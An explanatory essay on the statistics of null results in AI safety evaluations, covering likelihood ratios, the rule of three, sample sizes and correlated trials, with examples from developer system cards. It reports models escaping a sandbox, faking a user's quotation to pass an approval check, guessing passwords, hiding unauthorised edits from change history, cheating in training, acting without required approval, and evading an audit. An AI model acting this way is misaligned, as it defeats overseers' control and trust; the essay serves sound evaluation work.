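# What a "no cases found" statement in an AI safety evaluation can support

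## What a "no cases found" statement claims

A "no cases found" statement reports that somebody searched an AI model's behaviour for something dangerous and did not find it. Developers of large AI models publish such statements in the safety reports that accompany their releases. Anthropic published one in its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single language model. In the summary, the company writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of several behaviours, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), overtly malicious actions and long-horizon strategic deception (deception that a model keeps up over a long stretch of work).

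A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its testing, capabilities and risks. An evaluation is a test in which the developer or an outside party gives the model a task and scores what it does. Deployment monitoring is the screening of a model's behaviour in actual use. Here that means use inside Anthropic, where automated monitors screen the company's own traffic after the fact, including evaluation transcripts. A null result means that an evaluation or deployment monitoring found no case of the behaviour being searched for (the target behaviour).

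### Four readings of one sentence

A reader can take Anthropic's sentence to mean that the monitors flagged no case, that no case occurred in the traffic they searched, that the behaviour's rate is below some value, or that the model would never do such a thing. Each claim goes further than the one before, and evidence for one may be little or no evidence for another.

The claim that the monitors flagged no case is about the monitors and the people who run them, and Anthropic can check it against its own records. In the body of the card, Anthropic words the claim more exactly, writing that its monitoring "did not surface any instance". A transcript has to pass through several stages before anybody at Anthropic treats it as a finding. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the document in which Anthropic describes the set-up, lists the steps: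 automated monitors flag suspicious transcripts, a further stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then review about 50 a week by hand. The sentence in the card remains true even if a real case is missed at any of these stages.

A "no cases found" statement supports the conclusion that no case occurred in the searched traffic only if the stages would have caught one. The same card describes a case that was found late. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and in one of thousands of trials the model exploited a flaw to read files outside it. The partner discovered only after going back over earlier results that an older model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, raised the same issue in a letter to Anthropic about three security incidents.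 The letter asked whether Anthropic, having reviewed 141,006 runs, could now affirm that those three were the only ones.

A claim about the rate also covers traffic of the same kind that nobody searched. It needs a count of trials, where a trial is one independent chance for the behaviour to occur and be seen. It also needs a formula that turns zero cases in that many trials into an upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the result. Anthropic gives no such number for sandbagging or strategic deception. In the same paragraph, it does give one for some milder behaviours ("fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions"), and a hasty reader may assume that Anthropic applies it to sandbagging and strategic deception too.

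The claim that the model would never do it covers every circumstance, including those that no monitor has recorded yet. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on an earlier model gives a reason for caution. Researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave under particular conditions, then ran their alignment audit on it. The audit did not catch the model, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all previous exercises and the company's monitoring did detect this one's harmful behaviour. The September card also reports that outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents that the company has disclosed.

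### Two maxims about absence

Anthropic's sentence therefore directly supports the narrowest claim. Statisticians and philosophers have long considered how much such a statement should raise confidence in the wider claims, and people usually answer by quoting one of two maxims.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (BMJ, 1995), the medical statisticians Altman and Bland objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no statistically significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the investigators showed there was no difference, when usually they only failed to show that there was one. Many trials are too small to detect a real difference reliably. Altman and Bland cite a *New England Journal of Medicine* survey of 71 such trials, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

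Their worst example was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference they cared about was real. They nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval (the range of differences that the data left open) included gaps in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Such mistakes made doctors slow to appreciate clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had reached significance individually, but the pooled trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

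The opposing maxim is that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, though sometimes very weak evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober defends a version of it in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). He discusses cases such as the fossil record, where the question is how much the failure to find an intermediate form should count against the idea that two species share an ancestor. On this view, failing to find something lowers the probability that it exists whenever its existence would have made finding it more likely.

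An essay on the site Read the Sequences sets out the short proof. Let H be the hypothesis that the behaviour is present and E the event that the search finds it. The probability of H before the search is a weighted average of its probability after a find and its probability after no find:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If finding a case would raise the probability of H above P(H), then finding none must lower it below P(H), because P(H) is a weighted average of the two resulting probabilities. This proof establishes the direction of the change but not its size, which is what Altman and Bland were worried about.

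### The likelihood ratio

The quantity that fixes the size is the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if the behaviour is present, divided by how probable it is if the behaviour is absent. A ratio of 1 means that the result was equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind. For a null result, the closer the ratio comes to 0, the stronger the evidence of absence. The rule for using it is

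posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior is the probability one gives the hypothesis before seeing the result, the posterior is the probability afterwards, and odds are a probability divided by its complement.

Two properties of the search determine the ratio. Sensitivity is the probability that the detection method flags a case that is really there. A false positive is a flag on a trial in which the behaviour did not occur. Suppose a set of transcripts holds either one case or none. The likelihood ratio of a clean search is then

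(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − probability of a false positive)

with the false-positive probability taken over the whole search. If people check every flag by hand and discard the false ones, the denominator is close to 1 and sensitivity does nearly all the work.

Two teams can publish the same "no cases found" statement even though their searches provide very different amounts of evidence. A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 that a case exists. If the first team's search had an 80% chance of catching the case, a clean result had a 20% chance if the case was there and was certain if it was not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.2, the posterior odds are 0.2 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If the second team's search had only a 10% chance of catching the case, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability falls only to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

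The starting point matters too. The table gives the probability that the case is there after a clean search, assuming no false positives.

| Prior | Sensitivity 10% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 64% |

Someone who was fairly sure that the transcripts contained a case should still think so even if the better of the two searches finds none. Readers will still disagree about priors, and a developer can do little about that, but it can give them the information they need to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the same for all of them.

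The same calculation applies to the octreotide trial. A test at the conventional 5% threshold gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. The trial also had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference was real. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% likely either way, so the ratio was about 1 and the investigators learned next to nothing about the difference they were looking for. If the trial had been large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the same result would have had a ratio of 0.10/0.95, and a reader who started out 50% confident that the difference was real would have dropped to about 10%. Altman and Bland's warning applies to the actual trial and Sober's principle to the larger one, so the two maxims are compatible once we account for how likely the search was to find a real difference.

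The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses one compares, so the same result can support the four readings of Anthropic's sentence to different degrees. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates it for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, assuming the prompts behave as independent trials. If the question is whether a model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time, finding no cases has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which lowers a reader's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and confidence falls only to 44%. If the question is whether the model could produce the output under any prompting, Kaur puts the ratio for rare behaviours at approximately 1, so finding no cases can be almost worthless as evidence for "never".

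A clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed harm. In Kaur's comparison at the 1% rate, 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm would, and the observed harm is stronger evidence only at lower rates. Kaur also shows that a high catch rate is not enough to make a clean result informative. If a red-team campaign (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour) succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and acceptably safe models, its failure is no evidence of which kind of model was tested.

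In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that geologists and palaeontologists argue from missing evidence even where a find was never likely. This is an objection to the idea that an absence counts only when one strongly expected a find. Brewer proposes instead that an absence is useful because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect the missing evidence to the conclusion.

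This is only a small problem for the likelihood ratio, which requires only that a find be *more* likely on one hypothesis than on the other. The ratio is near 1 when a find is improbable on both. But Brewer's advice to check the assumptions when a search finds nothing is sound.

### Questions to put to the statement

Five questions can check the assumptions behind a sentence like Anthropic's. They are best asked in this order, because a count of trials means little until one knows what the searchers were counting, and sensitivity can only be defined for a specific behaviour.

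1. What did the searchers count as a case, and where did they look? Anthropic reports in the same card that Fable 5.1 once got past a check requiring the user's approval by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. The company lists this under circumventing restrictions. A search for deception of any kind, and not only the long-horizon strategic kind, would arguably not have come back empty.
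2. How many trials did the search include? Thousands of completions from a handful of sessions may amount to only a few independent chances to see the behaviour.
3. How sensitive was the method? The direct way to find out is to feed it cases known to contain the behaviour and count how many it flags.
4. How does the developer word the figure, if there is one? "Fewer than 0.01%" could be a share of completions, of sessions or of users, and it could describe what the monitors flagged or set a limit on what the model did.
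5. Does the result carry over to use? Customers bring tasks that the developer's staff do not, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

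## Establishing what was counted and where

Before doing any arithmetic on a null result, a reader should write down the target behaviour, the rule for identifying a case of it, what counts as a trial, the material searched and the version of the model that produced the material. The developer has some freedom over all five, and any one of these choices can bring the count to zero without any change in how the model behaves.

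### The counting rule

Developers usually name a target behaviour with an ordinary word such as deception or cheating. They then need a counting rule, which a person or program can apply to a transcript to get a yes or no. Two reasonable rules for the same word can give very different counts.

Anthropic reports an example from Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. The company had another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, look for episodes (single attempts at a task) in which Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Opus 4.8 flagged roughly 20% of episodes, but Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in only about 0.06%. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of tasks, but that can hardly explain a 300-fold gap.

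A reviewer who checked 1,000 episodes would expect about 200 cases under a rule that counts attempts. Under a rule that counts only rewarded cheating, the reviewer would expect 0.6 cases and have a 55% chance of finding none. Rewarded cases are relevant to whether training reinforced cheating, while attempts are relevant to what the model will try. Anthropic adds that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context, so the broader rule probably also counts some acceptable conduct.

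Kaur concludes that a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for provoking the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (the kind of harm and attacker that the evaluators have in mind) and the sampling. For example, a judge that flags borderline outputs gives the same model a higher rate than one that lets them pass. If a broad scoring rule yields no cases, any narrower rule within it will also yield none. But a narrow rule can exclude cases that a broader one would count, so a developer's report that it found no "clear" cases leaves open whether there were borderline ones.

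### Three figures for credential misuse

One count of zero in the September card depends on both the counting rule and the material searched. Anthropic ran a classifier (a program that decides whether to flag a transcript) over the training episodes to find those in which a model used or searched for credentials it should not have, such as passwords and access keys. The company designed it to flag "only clear-cut cases", which reduces false positives but misses more real cases.

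Anthropic first applied the classifier to a fixed set of training environments, the simulated computer systems and tasks in which a model practises. These were old enough to have been used to train the earliest models in the comparison. The classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes there, and none of Mythos 5.1's. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which includes newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes, counting attempts that the model abandoned or corrected by itself.

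The third figure comes from a targeted test. While reviewing transcripts by hand, Anthropic's staff noticed that some training tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. These tasks rewarded guessing common passwords, such as "admin123". The company then built an evaluation with the same kind of login wall, using environments that had not shown the problem in training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login in 100% of rollouts (complete runs through a task), and so did every other production Claude model. In around 20% of rollouts, Mythos 5.1 also tried to hack its environment in more serious ways.

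Zero, 0.43% and 100% are compatible because a flag requires three things to happen. Ignoring false positives,

share of trials flagged = share with an occasion for the behaviour × rate of the behaviour given an occasion × sensitivity

The login-wall test sets the first factor to 1 because every rollout presents the model with a locked screen, which ordinary training episodes seldom do. As an invented example, if 1% of episodes offered an occasion to misuse credentials, the model misused them every time, and the classifier caught 43% of the cases, it would flag 0.43% of all episodes. If an environment never offers an occasion, the product is zero whatever the model is inclined to do.

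The counting rules differ as well. In the login-wall test, Anthropic counted credential-seeking of any kind, whereas a classifier restricted to clear-cut cases might not flag a single guess at a default password. The zero and the 0.43%, however, come from the same model and classifier, so the difference between them has to come from the environments. To produce the overall figure, the remaining episodes would have to average 0.86% if the fixed set made up half of all episodes, or 4.3% if it made up nine-tenths.

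The zero on the older environments is little evidence that Mythos 5.1 does not misuse credentials, or even that it had improved on its predecessors, though a reader who saw only that result would probably have concluded one or the other. No model in the comparison reached 0.01% on those environments, yet every production Claude model guessed at the login wall. We should expect a rate of about zero on the older environments even from a model that misuses credentials whenever it has the chance, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

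Anthropic sensibly used the fixed set so that it could compare models on the same tasks. The 100% is also limited, because it covers only what the model does when it reaches a login wall without a password, which does not happen in most tasks.

### The material searched

The opportunity for a behaviour can also disappear between tests. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, and repaired the flaw. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 was evaluated only after the repair, so the company has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done with the flaw still in place. A count of zero for Opus 5 on that exploit would be accurate, but it could not be used to compare the two models.

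Transcripts that gave no occasion for the behavior also lower a rate if searchers leave them in the total. In the same card, Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.1 mentions a grader, meaning whatever will score its work. Mentions don't count if the prompt had already told the model about the grader, but those transcripts stay in the total as negatives. Anthropic recalculated the rates without them, and the ranking of its four groups of tasks did not change. Developers could do the same check on a null result by reporting how many trials remain after removing those in which no case could have occurred.

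The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* lays out the stages of Anthropic's search for anyone who had taken advantage of the missing filters. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the people in the chats had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

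People therefore read 92 transcripts, and the zero for the rest of the 133 million chats depends on Sonnet 5's screening. It also depends on the word "clearly", because the staff did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations (helpful for both legitimate work and harm). Laying out the stages at least lets a reader see where a case might have been missed.

A search can cover a lot of material and still leave out the kind in which the behaviour occurs. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.1, before letting staff use it widely in coding tools. About a dozen teams or testing tracks ran in parallel, and one of them replayed a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 card for the model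 that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

The company's retrospective gives several reasons. The worst behaviours were rare and tended to occur in very long working sessions, which are hard to imitate with its automated auditor. Only a small group had access, which limited the variety of situations, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The clean result was informative about blatant failures in short sessions, but much less informative about the long sessions that had worried the company most.

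### The trial

Most test results can be counted in more than one unit. Anthropic tests how well its models resist prompt injection while using a web browser. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions where the model will read them. The test's attacker makes ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without the product's safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, so the chance that one attempt works is 2.64%. Those successes fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios, so the chance that an attacker with ten attempts gets through at least once is 9.1%.

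With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded, so the rate is 0% whether we count attempts or scenarios. But "none of 1,100 attempts" is probably not ten times as much evidence as "none of 110 scenarios", because the successes without those safeguards were clustered, which suggests that attempts in the same scenario are not independent.

Problems also arise when a report counts cases in one unit and runs the test in another. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The company gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, or 1,640 in total. It reported four cases of a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Per prompt, the rate is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, and Kaur gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

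Users receive responses, however, and these figures aren't enough to calculate the rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. If the company instead flagged prompts on an average or a majority of the five responses, the other 324 prompts could have produced more.

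The number of responses sampled per prompt matters even when a test finds no cases. According to Kaur, the card mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. A test that samples one response per prompt would miss a prompt like that about half the time. A test that samples five and flags the prompt if any is harmful would miss it only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's announcement post, *Claude 2*, gives the result of an internal red-teaming evaluation only as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses, so readers cannot recover any count from it.

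Evaluators are especially likely to count too many trials when they red-team by hand. Suppose an expert sends a model a hundred probes, uses each reply to write the next probe and never obtains a harmful output. Kaur counts this as one trial, because every probe depends on the ones before it. If the expert starts with a mistaken idea of where the model is weak, all hundred may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the method in their own favour is to count the probes as a hundred separate trials.

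A single campaign can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptably safe one. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should lower that to 10%. If the unsafe model produced harm on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But the 90% must be a measured success rate for whole campaigns.

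### The model version

A developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and its staff may work with several before the final version exists. All the severe incidents Anthropic describes in the Mythos Preview card came from earlier versions. In a few of them, the model did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Once, it found a way to edit files without permission and made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. When Anthropic monitored transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, it found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million, and no clear case from the final version.

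Whether this shows an improvement depends on how many transcripts came from the final version, which Anthropic does not state alongside the claim. Suppose the earlier versions covered something up once per million transcripts on average, the later training did not change that rate, and the monitors catch every case. A search of 200,000 transcripts from the final version would still find no cases 82% of the time. A search of three million would find none only 5% of the time, so finding none would make it reasonable to infer that the rate had fallen.

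Anthropic adjusted the training several times with these behaviours in mind, which is separate evidence of a real improvement. But the company writes that the propensities "do not appear to be completely absent" in the final model, and that cover-ups may be more common in other kinds of use.

Cases from earlier snapshots show that a very similar model displayed the behavior. They don't prove that the final model would, but they justify a higher prior than for a model with no such history. A developer may want to add the earlier versions' transcripts to the final version's total to claim a larger search. This is legitimate only if the versions behave alike, and then the earlier cases belong in the count too, so it is no longer zero.

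A product name can also cover more than one model. In about 16% of attempts in the browser test, Anthropic's safeguards handed the Fable 5.1 session over to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Those attempts account for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. A claim about the product has to include all 29, but a claim about Fable 5.1 itself might include only the other eight.

### A checklist

| What to write down | What to conclude if it is missing |
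|---|---|
| **Target behaviour**, precisely enough to tell it from similar ones | The zero may cover only the most extreme form |
| **Counting rule**: who or what decided, and how they treated attempts and borderline cases | Assume that attempts and borderline cases did not count |
| **Trial**: the unit, the number of trials and the responses per prompt, with cases counted in the same unit | Use the largest unit that the design suggests, such as the campaign rather than the probe. Without a number, draw no conclusion about a rate |
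| **Material searched**: its source, the filtering stages and the share of trials that offered an occasion | Apply the zero only to what the method screened. If there may have been no occasion, give it little weight |
| **Model version**: snapshot, safeguards and any fallback models | Do not assume that the zero describes the released model |

Readers will often find gaps. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of cases and an exact number of trials for a harm rate. The right-hand column fills each gap with the assumption that would have made a zero easiest to obtain. If the developer's conclusion still holds under that assumption, the omission does not matter much. Otherwise, the result supports only the claim that the method flagged no case. A gap is not evidence that the behaviour occurred. Kaur points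 out that laboratories already hold the missing data, so it is worth asking for.

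## Turning zero cases into an upper bound

Once a developer has fixed its counting rule, trials and model version, it can report that it found no cases in n trials, and a short calculation turns that result into an upper bound on the rate of cases. The bounds calculated here assume a detector that flags every real case and nothing else. Real detectors miss cases, so the true rate could be higher than these bounds.

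### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of producing the behaviour, independently of the others. One trial comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and all n come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

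p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (JAMA, 1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it again in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), this time for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their keyhole operations. By the rule, 300 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 1%.

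| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |

The shortcut always slightly overestimates the upper bound, which is the safer direction, and the difference hardly matters beyond about 30 trials. The numerator is 2.3 instead of 3 for 90% confidence, and 4.6 for 99%.

The exact column is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any number of cases. Its upper limit is the highest rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no more cases than the test found. With no cases, that condition is the equation above. The textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless here because it gives 0% plus or minus 0%.

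A report should also say whether its bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, which raises the numerator from 3 to 3.7. For 110 clean trials, the upper limit is 3.3% instead of 2.7%. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two language models with access to tools, states that each of its bounds is one-sided and that a count such as 0 out of 33 does not prove universal failure.

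With one case the numerator rises to about 4.7, and with two cases to 6.3. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because it is no longer simple once a case is found, so people comparing several options may use it for one and a different method for the rest. For example, in Anthropic's browser test with the strongest safeguards on, an attack succeeded in one of 110 scenarios against Fable 5 and in none against Fable 5.1. Someone who compared the observed 0.9% for Fable 5 with the 2.7% bound for Fable 5.1 would conclude that the newer model was worse. The upper bounds are 4.2% for Fable 5 and 2.7% for Fable 5.1.

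### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that if evaluators repeatedly calculate bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds will be at or above the true rate. After a clean run of 520 prompts, either the model's rate is below 0.57% or the evaluators got a result that a model with a higher rate would give less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, because a reader with good reason to expect a high rate may still find a lucky run more plausible than a low rate. The 0.57% is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero.

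Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, after n clean trials there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the earlier bound with one extra trial. For 520 prompts, this lowers the bound from 0.574% to 0.573%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and produces a bound of about 1.9/n, or 0.37% for 520 prompts.

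Statisticians use both priors when they want the prior to have little influence, yet the two bounds differ by more than a third. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to choose a prior that reflects existing knowledge. Suppose a model's predecessor showed the behaviour in ten of 500 trials, and a reader gives those trials full weight in judging the new model. After 110 trials of the new model with no cases, the reader's mean estimate of the rate falls from 2% to 10/610, or 1.6%. Someone who started with a uniform prior would have a mean estimate of 0.9%.

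The same paper warns that using upper bounds as a precaution can backfire in later calculations. For example, a developer with a 0.57% bound for its old model and a measured rate of 0.4% for its new one may think the new model is safer. But the old model's true rate might be 0.1%, in which case the pessimistic figure makes the new model look better than it should.

### How often a model with a given rate passes

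The formula (1 − p)^n also gives the chance that a test of size n finds no cases in a model with a known rate p. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability and tabulates it for a range of test sizes, some of which are shown below.

| True rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
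| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that produces harmful output on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing none on a benchmark the size of AdvBench. On the largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined, which has 2,100 items, the chance is 12%.

A developer can do this calculation before running the evaluation. The detection limit of a search is the lowest true rate at which it would find at least one case with a chosen probability, here 95%. With a perfect detector, the limit comes from the same equation as the upper bound, so it is 0.57% for 520 prompts. That is far too few prompts for a developer who cares about a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of responses.

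Safety tests that run an AI agent only once per task are an extreme case of a small sample. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran nine models repeatedly through 20 tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run to check for damage. No model damaged the database on every run of any task. Among the models used to develop the test, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, and a single run would have missed the damage in such a combination 80% of the time on average.

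The most capable model in the study did damage on only one task, where it was supposed to wait for a board's approval before making a change. It made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would miss the problem about 84% of the time, and would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

### Choosing a sample size

Kaur calculates how many clean trials a developer needs to support claims of different strengths. The odds in the table below are for the rate at the top of each column against half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often.

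| What a clean result would do | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Happen less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The approximate formula behind the rows about odds is

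n ≈ −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

where τ is the likelihood ratio that the developer wants to reach and r is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one. The choice of r matters a lot. If the alternative is a model that never shows the behaviour, r is 0 and the requirement halves, so 230 clean trials instead of 458 reduce the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of ten.

Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Deploying is the better choice if the probability that the model is unsafe, times the cost of deploying an unsafe model, is no more than the probability that it is safe times the cost of an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe deployment costs L times as much as a delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall to 1/L. The test therefore has to supply

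τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

A regulator who considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials at a 1% rate. If the regulator instead starts from a 20% probability that the model is unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a ratio of 0.04 is enough, which takes 639 trials.

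These figures concern a single model. Showing that one model has a lower rate than another takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. Kaur finds that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 prompts with no cases are enough to bound one model's rate below 1%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that drop is 22.6%.

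### Weighing one failure against a clean sheet

Kaur finds that 520 clean prompts can carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. Over 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce 5.2 harms on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6. One harm is fewer than either rate predicts, so it is also evidence for the lower rate. The likelihood ratio of the 1% rate to the 0.5% rate is about 0.15 for one harm and 0.07 for none, so seeing none is stronger evidence for the lower rate.

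When the behaviour is rare, the order reverses, and finding one harm is stronger evidence than finding none. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the expected numbers of harms are 0.52 and 0.26. Finding none is unsurprising at either rate and has a ratio of 0.77, while finding one has a ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate. Kaur compares the logarithms of these ratios, and by that measure one harm provides 1.7 times as much evidence as none. At 0.01% and 0.005% it provides about 26 times as much, because the ratio for finding none is 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way.

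For n trials, the crossover comes at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r))

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts when r is one half. At twice that rate, 0.267%, one harm is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it favours the safer hypothesis. So only between 0.133% and 0.267% does a clean sheet outweigh a failure that actually counts against the model. This is a much narrower result than one might take from the claim that absence can be stronger evidence than harm.

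The comparison also applies only to questions about rates. As the behaviour becomes rarer, the ratio for one harm approaches 2, because the two rates differ by a factor of 2. If the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, Kaur puts the ratio for a reproduced failure at 1 divided by the probability of a false positive, which would be 100 if that probability were 1%.

### Correlated trials

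The calculation so far treats each trial as independent evidence. But evaluators often write many prompts from one template or run the same scenario several times, and trials from the same source tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call these groups clusters and measure the similarity within them by the intraclass correlation, ρ. When ρ is 0, trials in a cluster are no more alike than trials from different clusters, and when ρ is 1, they all have the same outcome, so the cluster provides only as much information as one trial.

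With m trials per cluster, the standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. Even a weak correlation produces a large design effect when clusters are big. In one of Kaur's examples, clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. If a 520-prompt benchmark had that structure, its effective sample size would be about 153, and finding no cases would bound the rate at roughly 2% instead of 0.57%.

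Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, draws about 45 questions from each of its underlying rules. The correlation within a rule averages 0.896 across 30 models, so the design effect is about 40 and the effective sample size is about 130. Khurdi found a much lower correlation between runs of the same model on the same task, 0.21 over 100 combinations of model and task and 0.12 among the models used in development. Khurdi also quotes 0.48 from an earlier benchmark, ClawsBench, but that figure is for continuous scores, so it is not strictly comparable.

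Adding more trials to the same clusters cannot make up for the loss, because the effective size of a cluster of m trials is m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as m grows. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same item ten times. The correlation between ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At Khurdi's correlation of 0.21, no number of runs on one task would be equivalent to more than about five independent trials.

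However, this limit applies to claims about tasks in general. For a claim about one particular task, repeated runs are independent draws from the same distribution and each counts fully toward the sample size, which is why 18 runs were enough to catch the approval failure. Evaluators therefore need to decide which claim they want to make before they split their runs between new scenarios, which are more useful for bounding the average rate, and repeats of a scenario they already consider dangerous, which are more useful for bounding the rate in that scenario.

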